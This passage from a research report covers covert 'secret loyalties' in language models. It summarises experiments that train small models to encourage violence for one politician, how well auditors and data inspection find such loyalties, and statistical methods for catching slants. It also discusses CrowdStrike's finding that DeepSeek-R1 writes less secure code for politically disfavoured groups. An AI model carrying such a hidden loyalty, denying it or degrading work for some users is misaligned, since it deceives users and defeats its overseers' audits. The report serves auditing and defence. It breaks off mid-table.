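Repeated exposure could make the real effect smaller, if users learn to distrust a model that keeps favouring one side, or larger, if they gradually absorb its view. Older media provide some evidence of lasting influence. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the arrival of Fox News in 1996 persuaded 3 to 8 per cent of its viewers to vote Republican. In the invented election with a lead of 10,000 votes, a chatbot had to change the votes of only 1.7 per cent of its users. However, Fox News viewers may watch political coverage for hours each week, while many people who ask a chatbot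 about an election may do so only once or twice.

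## Experiments that implant a narrow loyalty in small models

People often follow slanted advice, but an attacker can exploit this only by giving a model a slant that works reliably and goes unnoticed. In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger tested how reliably a narrow loyalty works in models of different sizes, and how much an auditor has to know to find it.

The experiments altered the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open-weight chatbot from the Chinese company Alibaba, to make them loyal to one politician. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help the politician, the altered model was supposed to encourage the user, even towards violence or sabotage. In every other conversation, it was supposed to behave like an ordinary assistant and refuse such requests.

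This loyalty requires slightly more of the model than a standard backdoor does. No fixed phrase triggers it, so the model has to understand a conversation well enough to recognise what the user intends and who would benefit. But the researchers chose the response in advance, and the model does not plan or look for opportunities to help the politician.

### How often the loyalty appeared

An implanted loyalty can fail by staying inactive when the attacker wants it to appear, or by appearing when the attacker doesn't want it to. Lamerton and Roger measured the first failure with the activation rate, the share of relevant conversations in which the model showed the loyalty at least once. They measured the second with selectivity, the share of other conversations in which the model correctly showed no loyalty. Some of these other conversations involved the politician the model was meant to be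 loyal to, but in the wrong situation, for example because the user had no extreme views or wanted to act against the politician. In others, a user with extreme views supported a different politician.

| Model size (parameters) | Activation rate | Selectivity, wrong situation | Selectivity, wrong politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
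| 32 billion | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% |

Each activation rate comes from 200 conversations and has a margin of error of about six or seven percentage points. The rates may also be slightly too high. An AI judge classified which conversations showed the loyalty, and when the researchers checked 50 of its classifications by hand, they disagreed with five, all false positives. Two of these errors were among the 14 relevant conversations that the judge had marked as loyal, so the true activation rate could be nearer 60 per cent.

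Even with a selectivity of 98 per cent, a loyalty can activate in many unintended conversations if the right situation is rare. Suppose users have a million conversations about the politician, 1,000 of them with an extreme supporter. The loyalty would activate in 700 of those. If it also activated in 2 per cent of the rest, it would appear in about 20,000 conversations where the attacker did not want it, and the press would soon report that the chatbot was urging ordinary users to violence. The real number would probably be much lower, because half of the wrong-situation tests involved users with extreme views, who are uncommon in practice. In ordinary chats, the altered models' word probabilities hardly differed from the originals'. Still, an attacker who wants rare and shocking behaviour needs very high selectivity. The purchasing assistant needs less, since an unplanned recommendation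 of a reputable supplier would alarm nobody.

### Size and the amount of training

The smallest model can run on an ordinary laptop, yet its loyalty activated as often as that of a model about 20 times larger. This is strong evidence that a covert loyalty does not always need a capable model, at least when the model only has to recognise a kind of situation and respond in a set way.

The small model may have had less to learn, however. Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an AI agent from Anthropic that audits other models by posing as a user. When Petri played an extreme supporter of the politician, even the unaltered 1.5-billion-parameter model seemed loyal in 14 of 20 audits, because it often helped with harmful requests. Its training may have mostly taught it when to refuse. In their online summary, Lamerton and Roger say the two smaller models gave harmful answers so broadly that it was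 hard to attribute them to loyalty to this politician, whereas the largest model's were more clearly tied to him. The summary also reports an earlier round of tests in which the largest model was more selective, holding back in 85 per cent of the wrong situations compared with 75 and 73 per cent for the others. That difference disappeared in the paper's later, larger tests. A more capable model may still make a more precise agent, but the results give little reason to think that an attacker must wait for one.

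The amount of training needed was a greater constraint. For comparison, Lamerton and Roger gave the 7-billion-parameter model an ordinary backdoor, in which a set phrase made it declare its love for the politician. The backdoor worked every time after 896 training examples. The loyalty took about 60,000 conversations, or 67 times as many, to activate 70 per cent of the time. This is a first measure of the extra data that Kwon expected loyalties to need, though a general goal might need still more.

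Making the backdoor discreet also took more training examples than making it work. After about 1,000 examples, the model declared its love in response to 21 per cent of inputs without the phrase, and this rate fell to 1 per cent only by 16,000. An attacker who stopped training as soon as the backdoor worked would therefore have been easy to catch.

A slant towards one supplier is probably closer to the backdoor, since the model only needs to recognise a type of product and a company's name. Lamerton and Roger did not test such a slant. Other poisoning experiments have generally found that simple hidden behaviours take little data to install and can survive later safety training. The need for more data is a bigger obstacle for outsiders than for an insider who controls part of the training.

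### What auditors could find

Lamerton and Roger then tested whether an auditor who could only talk to the models would discover the loyalty. They prepared fixed sets of questions for auditors with different amounts of prior knowledge. The questions used five techniques, such as asking outright, writing the beginning of the model's answer for it, or letting the model write both sides of a conversation. They collected 30 answers from each model for each technique at each level of knowledge.

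| What the auditor knew | Revealing answers, across all five techniques | Highest rate for any one technique |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| The situation that activates this loyalty | 0% | 0% |
| The politician, but not the situation | 3–6% | 17% |
| Both the politician and the situation | 5–17% | 33% |

(The figures are for the three main models.)

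None of the questions revealed the loyalty unless the auditor knew who the politician was, even when the auditor knew exactly which situation triggered it. With 150 answers from each model, a measured rate of zero is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 2 per cent. An earlier, smaller version of the experiment found nothing from direct questioning even when the auditor knew who the politician was, but the larger version found a rate of 17 per cent.

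These percentages are shares of answers, not of successful audits. When the auditor knew which politician was involved, each of the three main models gave five to nine revealing answers to 150 questions, and the unaltered models gave none. An auditor who suspected the right politician might therefore have caught all three.

But a real auditor would find those answers harder to recognise than the researchers did. Models often invent hidden loyalties when pressed, so Lamerton and Roger counted an answer only if it named the right politician, situation and behaviour. Across all the models they audited, including the unaltered ones, their AI judge marked 106 answers as revealing, and they accepted 71 after checking. They could check the answers this way because they had planted the loyalty. An outside auditor would have to tell genuine confessions from invented ones without knowing what the real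 loyalty was.

Petri did no better until it had both facts. Before then, it gave the altered models about the same scores as the unaltered ones. With both facts, the researchers found the loyalty in 40 to 50 per cent of its audits of the three main models. However, 14 of the 20 audits of the unaltered small model were suspicious, so a count like this means little without a comparison.

The best comparison changed only the politician's name. When the researchers asked the 7-billion-parameter model the fixed questions about the situation and the politician, 9 of 50 answers were revealing, compared with 2 to 4 of 50 for each of four other politicians. The samples are too small to be conclusive, but Petri's audits found a difference in the same direction on three of its four scores. A matched control can therefore help confirm a suspicion.

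Using this method to search for an unknown loyalty takes many more audits, because the auditor has to try every combination of principal and situation. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* is fairly optimistic about this, since it counts only about 25 high-priority principals, such as senior officials in rival states and the heads of AI companies. If there were 40 situations to test for each principal (an invented number) and each combination took 20 audits, the search would take 20,000 audits, which a large AI company could probably afford for an important model. With the 2,000 principals in the article's broadest count, which includes technical staff at AI companies, it would take 1.6 million. Neither list includes ordinary companies that might want more customers, so an auditor who followed either one would never test for loyalty to the purchasing assistant's supplier.

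People with access to a model's weights can use other methods, such as finetuning. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, models that already had a narrow hidden behaviour were faster than control models at learning to show it broadly. Lamerton and Roger conclude that defenders will probably need to examine models' internals and training data, as well as question the models.

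### Inspecting the training data

The developer could also look for the poisoned examples. To test this, Lamerton and Roger trained three more models on data with a smaller share of harmful conversations. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each set were as training data, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Share of harmful conversations | Activation rate of the resulting model | Conversations with the top rating that were harmful |
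|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 1 of 3 |

Adding harmless data barely weakened the loyalty, but it lowered the inspection's precision, the share of flagged conversations that were really harmful, from 71 to 33 per cent. The counts are tiny, but precision fell because fewer harmful conversations received the top rating, while each sample had two harmless ones that did.

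The problem would be much worse if harmful conversations were a smaller share of the data, as a careful attacker might arrange. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful, and the monitor gives its top rating to 40 of those and to 2 per cent of the rest. Staff would then have to find the 40 among about 2,000 false alarms. But an attacker may not be able to go that low. Lamerton and Roger kept the amount of harmful data roughly constant and added more harmless data, so they did not show that a loyalty can take hold with fewer harmful examples.

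Lamerton and Roger still consider the inspection effective, because a reviewer has to find only one bad example. Their online summary calls the data blatant. It showed an assistant giving a user practical guidance on political violence, and there is no innocent explanation for including that. The result is therefore much less reassuring about crude loyalties with milder behaviour. A conversation that recommends a reputable computer supplier has an obvious innocent explanation, so a reviewer would probably find the bias only by counting how often each supplier appeared.

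Text can also carry traces that a reader cannot see. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, secretly instructed a model to want to harm its users but to act helpfully, and removed any answers that looked suspicious. GPT-4.1 could not tell the remaining answers from those of a model without the instruction, scoring 0.48 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A statistical comparison using a model that had only been pre-trained scored 0.94 when it combined 30 answers. This method could improve data inspection, but the inspector has to guess the hidden intention first, and Amram planted the intention with a prompt rather than by training.

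### Whether a loyalty spreads and gives itself away

Misgeneralisation could hinder attackers, because users would notice a loyalty that spread as widely as the one in Banerjee's Korean example. Lamerton and Roger found that a loyalty can spread, but that an attacker can largely prevent this.

The researchers trained the three main models partly on conversations in which the model should refuse. They trained another 7-billion-parameter model without these conversations, and its loyalty spread.

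| Conversation | How often this model showed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Extreme user wants to help the politician | 77% |
| Extreme user wants to act against the politician | 39% |
| Extreme user supports a different politician | 19% |
| User has no extreme views | 5% |

The true figure may be about 13 per cent rather than 19, because the AI judge was least reliable on those conversations. The model showed the loyalty in 9 of 17 conversations about one politician who resembled the intended one, and in none of 11 about a politician who did not. It seems to have learned to encourage extremists in conversations about a certain kind of politician.

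The loyalty hardly spread in the main models, with at most one activation in 100 for the wrong politician. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* cites this as a reason to doubt that misgeneralisation will stop attackers. The contrast also fits a hypothesis in Evans (2025), *Emergent Misalignment*, that bad behaviour spreads when nothing in the training encourages good behaviour elsewhere. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that such spreading depended heavily on minor features of the training data, including answer length, which gives defenders another reason not to rely on it.

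The loyalty's tendency to spread probably hinders outsiders more than insiders. An insider can test the finished model, see where the loyalty has spread and correct it, whereas someone who has slipped examples into another company's data may see the result only after release, if at all. Spreading doesn't always expose the attacker, either. A model that favoured every politician from one camp would seem to have an ordinary political bias, which might make it harder to work out who had planted the loyalty.

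A loyalty can also be too narrow. The main models failed to show theirs in about 30 per cent of relevant test conversations, and in half or more of Petri's audits even when Petri was given both facts. In the models trained on diluted data, Petri triggered the loyalty in only 3 of 60 such audits. Petri was simulating almost exactly the kind of user for whom the researchers had designed the loyalty, so a real extremist might also have received an ordinary refusal. These loyalties were hard to find partly because they did not work very well. That reduces the harm they could do, but it also weakens the claim that an effective loyalty would be just as hard to detect. Lamerton and Roger think that a well-resourced attacker with better data could make such a loyalty work more reliably, but nobody knows whether the resulting model would still pass the same audits.

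### Subtler loyalties and larger models

The models in these experiments were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the researchers could alter them freely, whereas an attacker inside a company would have to get past colleagues, security controls and any later training. The researchers tested only one principal and one kind of situation, and no real user ever talked to the models. The experiments therefore show that it is possible to implant a narrow loyalty in a small model, but not that the loyalty would change what anyone did. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, whether current methods can produce a broader loyalty, in which the model decides for itself when and how to help, is still an open question.

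*Telling FIBS* (2026), which tests methods of detecting deception, includes a model whose loyalty is closer to the purchasing assistant's. When business customers ask about specialised computer chips, the model steers them towards renting the chips from a fictional company, Bird Labs. It denies this goal when asked, and behaves like the original model with users of the free service.

The audit results don't apply directly to a loyalty of that kind. Encouraging political violence is so shocking that a single example in the training data or in a conversation would be enough to start an investigation, but an auditor has to imagine an unusual user to elicit it. Biased advice about suppliers would appear in answers to questions any auditor might ask, but only as a small difference across many answers.

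## Statistical tests for small slants in a deployed model

An auditor needs a baseline to find a slant that shows only in averages. Lamerton and Roger could compare each altered model with the original, but a company's customers have no unaltered copy of its chatbot. Customers can only compare how the model treats one party with how it treats another, or with how other companies' models treat the same party.

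### From a suspicion to a comparison

Suppose an auditor wonders whether the invented purchasing assistant favours a supplier. The audit has six steps.

1. List the parties that the model might favour, in this case the main suppliers of office computers.
2. Write matched controls, exchanging the two suppliers' names in each pair of requests. If the model tends to pick the cheaper offer or the one it reads first, the exchange cancels this out.
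3. Send the requests many times, each in a new conversation, because a language model chooses its words partly at random.
4. Score the answers blind, so that whoever scores them doesn't know which version of the request produced each one.
5. Compare the averages, and calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large. This probability is the p-value.
6. Demand stronger evidence if there were many suppliers to test, since a few will stand out by luck.

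A p-value does not measure how large a bias is, so the auditor should report the size too. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) gives a general method for computing both for any change to a model's input.

Ten thousand answers to the same ten pairs of requests give precise information about those ten pairs but very little about the model's behaviour in general. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which has about 2 billion data points, deals with this by averaging all the results for each named entity before testing. The sample size is then the number of entities, so the volume of answers alone cannot make a trivial difference look significant.

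### How many answers a test needs

Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, which they call the significance level. They often aim for a power of 80 per cent, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that really exists. With those standards, the number of answers needed in each group is approximately:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

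Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates of some outcome in the two groups, such as the share of programs with a security flaw. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5 per cent risk and the 80 per cent power. For rates of 19 and 27.2 per cent, the top of the fraction is 7.85 × (0.154 + 0.198), or 2.76. The bottom is 0.082 squared, or 0.0067, so each group needs about 410 answers.

| Rates in the two groups | Difference (percentage points) | Answers needed in each group |
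|---|---|---|
| 19% and 27.2% | 8.2 | 410 |
| 50% and 55% | 5 | 1,560 |
| 19% and 20.9% | 1.9 | 6,900 |
| 50% and 51% | 1 | 39,000 |

The top row uses roughly the rates of flawed code that the security company CrowdStrike reported for DeepSeek-R1. The purchasing assistant is easier to test than its row indicates. If the auditor swaps the suppliers' names, a model with no preference would recommend each supplier half the time, so the auditor needs only one group of about 780 answers to compare with 50 per cent.

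The number of answers an auditor needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the rates. An attacker who halves the bias, and accepts half the benefit, therefore roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to detect it. An audit with 410 answers in each group would usually miss a rise from 19 to 20.9 per cent, so auditors who find nothing should state the smallest difference they could have detected.

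### Correcting for many comparisons

The 5 per cent risk of a false alarm applies to each test separately. With 25 possible principals and 40 situations for each, an auditor would run 1,000 tests and could expect about 50 false alarms from a model with no loyalty.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, each result needs a p-value below 0.00005, which keeps the risk of any false alarm to about 5 per cent. This thousandfold stricter threshold requires only about three times as many answers per test, because very large chance differences are so rare. *MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias, applied a refinement of this method, the Holm–Bonferroni correction, to sets of 72 and 96 tests.

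Auditors who can tolerate a few false alarms often control the false-discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results they report. They usually use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. With 42 tests and a target of 5 per cent, the auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/42, the next with 0.05 × 2/42, and so on. The auditor then reports the last result whose p-value is within its limit, along with all those ranked before it. If that result is tenth, its limit is 0.012, ten times the Bonferroni limit.

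This leniency helps most when many of the differences are real. If a planted loyalty is a model's only slant, its p-value will rank near the top, where the limits are almost as strict as Bonferroni's. If the model has dozens of harmless preferences, the procedure will correctly report many of them, and the auditor will still have to work out which, if any, of the reported slants was planted.

### Thirty million programs

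A study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in September 2026 showed how a very large audit can suggest a bias that does not exist. Eren, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Identity or Prompt Noise?*, had seven models write 30.73 million short Python programs for standard programming tasks. Each prompt also gave the model an irrelevant persona based on one of 20 gender labels, 112 countries or 234 occupations. The researchers checked whether each program worked and how closely it resembled a reference solution.

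In 12 of the 14 combinations of model and task set, the average resemblance varied more between countries than between occupations or genders. Sample size may explain this, because each country had fewer programs than each occupation or gender label, and averages from small samples vary more. If 20 per cent of programs failed whatever the persona, chance would typically move a country's failure rate by 4 percentage points with 100 programs, but by only 1.3 points with 1,000. An auditor who overlooked sample size might have reported that the models wrote different code for different nationalities.

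Eren and colleagues measured the effect of chance with a within-task permutation test. For each task, they randomly shuffled the country labels among the programs. This kept the number of programs per country the same within each task but removed any real connection between country and code. They repeated the shuffle 1,000 times, recalculating the spread between countries each time, and divided the real spread by the shuffled one. A ratio of 1 means the labels made no more difference than chance. For countries, the median ratio was 1.00.

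Shuffling within tasks matters because some tasks are harder than others. If the researchers had shuffled labels across all tasks, a country that happened to have more programs for hard tasks could have seemed to receive worse code.

Occupation had a small but real effect. The median ratio was 1.29, and the effect remained significant in 10 of the 14 combinations after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction across 42 tests. In the six combinations with complete data and high success rates, occupation affected the form of the code, such as its length and comments, but had no significant effect on whether it passed its tests. Code length typically differed between occupations by about a fifth of a line. Models ranked the occupations differently, so no occupation consistently received better or worse code. Gender labels had a median ratio of 1.35, but this may reflect the words in the prompt rather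 than gender, because grouping the same programs by the noun that described the persona produced nearly as many significant differences.

This is good evidence against a general national bias in how these models write code, but weaker evidence against a loyalty aimed at one country. A test of overall spread can easily miss a single target. If one country's average stood out from the other 111 by almost five times the usual chance variation, the spread across all countries would rise by only about 10 per cent. A test of that country alone would easily find the difference, so an auditor looking for a loyalty needs both kinds of test. Eren and colleagues also did not measure security, which an attacker would be most likely to target.

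### Differences that come from wording

Models change their answers in response to trivial edits, so swapping a name can change an answer even if the model has no view about the people named. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9 per cent of them. When they only reworded a sentence, it changed its answer to 14.1 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from the first rate.

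The researchers then revisited an earlier study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. Once they used rewording as the baseline, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, when chance alone would produce about six at a 5 per cent threshold. The same method still detected a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies, so using this baseline does not make every bias disappear.

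When testing for a loyalty, the direction of the changed answers matters more than their number. If swapping two suppliers' names changes 15 per cent of recommendations, but half of those changes favour each supplier, neither benefits overall. The auditor should therefore count the changes in each direction and repeat the test with several wordings.

A name can also carry information. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), models chose between ten skincare products with identical descriptions, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. They recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. A shopper might also prefer a familiar name, so an auditor looking for a loyalty should compare suppliers of similar fame. The auditor should also use the same language for every request. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) found that an AI search tool named a local supplier in every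 run when the question was in the local language, whereas global suppliers dominated its answers in English.

### Errors by the AI judge

A program can count how often a model recommends each supplier, but it takes judgement to decide whether an answer describes a government too mildly. Auditors usually give this work to another language model, because human reviewers are slow and expensive. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the judge model recognises 90 per cent of the answers that have the quality being tested, but also wrongly flags 30 per cent of those that don't.

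Suppose such a judge looks for favourable descriptions, and the true rates are 50 per cent for one government and 55 for another. It would report 60 and 63 per cent. The gap shrinks from five points to three, and an auditor would need more than two and a half times as many answers to detect it. Lee and colleagues recover the true rate with a formula from medical testing:

*true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

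Sensitivity is the share of favourable answers that the judge labels as favourable, here 90 per cent, and specificity is the share of other answers that it labels as not favourable, here 70 per cent. Auditors estimate both from a sample of answers that people have also scored.

If the judge has the same error rates for both governments, it can hide a real gap but cannot create a false one. Unequal error rates are more dangerous because they can create one. Suppose both true rates are 50 per cent and the judge correctly marks 90 per cent of favourable answers for each government, but wrongly marks unfavourable answers as favourable 30 per cent of the time for one government and 25 per cent for the other. It would report rates of 60 and 57.5 per cent, and collecting more answers would only make this false gap look more certain. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*,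 found a similar problem when comparing two models' answers to biology questions. The judge was much better at assessing one model than the other, so applying the same correction to both could give a confident result in the wrong direction.

Auditors can reduce the risk by removing names from the answers before the judge reads them and by checking the judge's accuracy separately for each group. But in one of Lee and colleagues' examples, people must score about 200 answers just to narrow a single rate to a range of 10 percentage points. For a slant of one or two points, auditors are better off choosing an outcome that a program can count.

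### Slants that recent audits have found

One of the better-controlled political audits is *PowerBench*, in which Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) tested 12 American and 12 Chinese models. They wrote 576 requests from people who wanted to gain power, reduce someone else's, or do both. They also wrote 192 control requests that models often refuse for reasons unrelated to power. They swapped the nationalities, so that an American asked for help against a Chinese rival in one version and a Chinese person asked for help against an American rival in the other. As a further check, they did the same with pairs of neutral countries.

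Refusal rates differed between the American and Chinese sides by at most 1.7 percentage points, compared with at most 0.5 for the neutral pairs. The models were more willing to help reduce the power of people from the United States or its allies than that of people from China or its allies, and this difference was statistically significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. American and Chinese models showed the same bias, so it does not look like loyalty to the developer's own country.

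The judge is a weak point in this result because the requests it read named the other party's nationality. The researchers checked it against people's judgements on only 60 conversations, too few to rule out unequal errors of a point or two. However, if the judge simply treated the nationalities differently, one might expect a similar bias in the control requests, and none appeared. The researchers also switched off the models' written reasoning, which might have affected the results.

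The audit could detect such a small average gap because it pooled 24 models. For this comparison, each model answered both requests in 1,152 power-related pairs once. By the sample-size formula, detecting a 1.7-point gap in one model could require about 7,000 answers per group, although matching the requests would reduce that number. A planted loyalty would probably be in only one company's models, so pooling them with other companies' models would dilute it.

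Commercial slants are much larger. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek models recommended their most frequent choice of brand or other entity in 70 to 76 per cent of 207 responses on average, regardless of the wording or the type of user. Such preferences can arise without anyone planting them. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product. The models usually answered Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one. In open models, such preferences strengthened when developers trained the model to prefer better answers. Yet in 260,000 of the training examples for one model family, Parikh found only three that presented the favoured brand in an answer marked as better.

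Parikh's comparison across companies helps find loyalties because most models have similar preferences. If nearly every model recommends Brooks, that is weak evidence that Brooks influenced any one of them. A model that differs from the others is more suspicious. Anthropic's models named Claude in 92 per cent of their recommendations of an AI assistant, while other companies' models named it in 15 per cent. Favouritism did not extend to other products, and Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other companies' models did.

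Even a gap of 77 points may have an innocent explanation, since a model might favour whichever model it identifies as. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested this by telling models that they were a different model. They then preferred the company behind that model, even when both were fictional. An auditor who suspects a model of favouring its maker should run the same control.

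### Silent updates and missing records

A company can change a model without renaming it, which complicates any audit that lasts for weeks. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 online model services from 10 providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent each service the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave for the next piece of text. They compared the average probabilities in adjacent 24-hour periods and flagged a change when the difference was large and far outside that service's usual variation. They found 37 suspected changes that the providers had not announced. They had also asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two declined to give details and two did not reply.

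If an auditor tests one supplier's name in March and another's in April, an update in between could create a difference between the results. Mixing the requests in random order avoids this, because an update then affects both groups equally, but it doesn't stop someone from adding a bias after the audit. Monitoring the model for changes can show when to repeat the audit. Hourly monitoring costs about 14 cents a year for each service, but only 23 per cent of the services the researchers could reach on one large platform supplied the necessary probabilities. The method also doesn't reveal what has changed, and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists many possibilities, from further training to a new system prompt. Chauvin and colleagues found that all the methods they tested had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, an inexpensive form of training that alters a model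 very slightly and that an attacker might well use.

Outsiders usually cannot see a company's logs either. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside auditors can often only send questions and read the answers, and the developer decides whether to allow even that. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that nobody has a complete view, since developers' own teams may miss behaviour that appears only in real use.

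The lack of logs matters less for detecting a slant than for estimating its harm. Matched controls isolate the effect of a supplier's name, but estimating the total harm also requires knowing how often people ask about office computers, which an auditor without logs has to guess. Logs would also show how often the model recommends each supplier, but not why, because people who ask about one supplier may have different needs from those who ask about another.

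In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated auditors estimating the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Asking more questions and using more computing power reduced the auditors' errors much more than access to the model's internals did, which makes sense because the difference is a property of the outputs. In other simulations, a dishonest developer answered some questions with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the final answers detected this no better than by guessing, and access to the internals helped considerably. The simulations used very small models with five input features, so the exact figures may not apply to chatbots. A developer that recognises an auditor's account could also serve it an unbiased model, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to reduce emissions during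 official tests. Auditors can make this harder by sending their questions through many ordinary accounts.

### Whether the list of principals is short enough

Banerjee is optimistic about testing for each plausible principal, partly because he expects that a loyalty would require fairly predictable misbehaviour, which realistic tests could provoke. The statistics largely support him for his shorter list of about 25 principals. Testing 40 situations for each principal would require 1,000 tests. With a Bonferroni correction, detecting a rise from 19 to 20.9 per cent in each situation would take about 42 million answers in total, compared with the 30.73 million programs in the Los Alamos study. Detecting a rise to 27.2 per cent would take only about 2.5 million.

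For the longer list of 2,000 principals, detecting the smaller rise would take about 4.8 billion answers. An auditor could avoid collecting many of these by screening every combination with a small sample, then using new answers to retest only those that stand out. Screening would still miss some small biases, and every combination that stood out by chance would need a larger test.

To test for loyalty to the ordinary companies that both lists leave out, an auditor can list decisions more easily than possible principals. The auditor can ask open questions, such as which supplier of office computers a small firm should use, and count the names in the answers. Parikh's study did this for 42 kinds of product without starting from a suspected brand. If one model names a supplier much more often than other companies' models do, the auditor can investigate that supplier as a candidate principal,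 using matched controls.

When the topic is unknown as well, software can propose what to test. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 30 sample applications for jobs, loans or university places and asked which features might affect a decision. Their system then wrote versions of each application with and without each feature, and counted how often the decision changed in each direction. It used a Bonferroni correction and stopped testing a feature early when the evidence was already strong or a significant result seemed unlikely, which cut the work by about a third. It found biases, typically of 2 to 6 percentage points, that the models did not mention in their written reasoning. Some were familiar, such as a preference for female applicants, but one model also favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job did not require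 it.

The researchers also planted secret biases in a model through its system prompt, and their system found 85 per cent of them. But the system can find only biases that the proposing model suggests. That model bases its suggestions on the sample applications, so the system is unlikely to test for a bias involving a supplier, university or country that never appears in them.

Some loyalties also can't be tested by swapping one name for another. A model that served an oil company might never favour the company by name, but might describe the costs of climate regulation a little more vividly than the benefits. An auditor could measure this slant by comparing the model's answers with those of other models. But many people and companies would benefit from the slant, so the measurement would not show which of them, if any, had paid for it.

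## Worse code for disfavoured groups: the DeepSeek-R1 tests

A biased model can give slanted advice, but it can also do the same job less well for some people than for others, which is known as selective degradation. This sabotage needs very little skill. To write worse code for a disfavoured group, a model only has to recognise the group's name and make more of the mistakes it already makes, whereas the coding agent in Banerjee and Aarne's fictional scenario had to hide useful security flaws in working software. But the attacker has less control, because nobody has chosen the flaws and unrelated criminals may find them first.

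The best-known possible case is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. That November, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote less secure code when its prompt mentioned groups or places that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers politically sensitive.

### CrowdStrike's 121 prompts

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1's raw weights, so that no filter in DeepSeek's app could affect the results. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in 10 areas of security, such as databases and cryptography, and put a one-line system prompt before each. The plain version described the model only as a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added who the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company in Taiwan, which had no bearing on the task. The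 researchers ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the prompt, for a total of 30,250 requests.

Another AI model then rated each program's security from 1 to 5. With no trigger words in the prompt, 19 per cent of R1's programs were vulnerable. When the code was for an industrial control system "based in Tibet", the share was 27.2 per cent. (Such systems run equipment like pumps and power stations.) CrowdStrike also reports that code was significantly less secure when the prompt mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim people in western China) or Falun Gong (a religious movement that China bans).

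Some of the flaws were serious. In a payment program for a Tibetan financial institution, R1 wrote secret values directly into the code and handled users' data insecurely, yet said the program followed PayPal's best practices. In a follow-up test, the researchers asked R1 for a complete website for Uyghurs. The site looked finished, but it never checked whether a visitor had logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. Every repeat had severe flaws, and 35 per cent stored passwords insecurely. A similar request for a football fan club produced much milder flaws. However, the researchers put several triggers in the Uyghur request, and they give no counts for the football site.

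CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model, which DeepSeek had made by training a version of Meta's Llama on R1's answers. CrowdStrike reports that this model often showed even more extreme biases, but again gives no figures. If that is right, a slant passed from R1 to the smaller model through ordinary training.

### How strong the Tibet result is

Each version of the prompt produced 250 responses, so 27.2 per cent is 68 programs. If the 19 per cent also comes from 250 responses, it is 47 or 48 programs. The standard error, which is the typical size of chance variation in the gap between two such rates, is then:

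*√[(0.19 × 0.81 + 0.272 × 0.728) ÷ 250] = 0.0375, or about 3.75 percentage points*

The 8.2-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors (p ≈ 0.03), which would be significant if CrowdStrike had planned only this comparison. But there were 120 other versions to compare with the plain prompt, and chance alone would produce gaps this large in three or four of them. To be significant after a Bonferroni correction, the gap would have to be about 3.5 standard errors, or 13 points. Even if CrowdStrike had measured the baseline perfectly, the Tibet gap would still be only about 3 standard errors.

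The plain prompt is also a poor control, because it mentions neither Tibet nor an industrial control system. The Washington Post had published figures with a closer control in September 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that 22.8 per cent of programs for industrial control systems were flawed when the prompt named no group. Nearly half of the 8.2-point gap therefore seems to come from the type of system.

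| Comparison | Rates of flawed code | Gap (percentage points) | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
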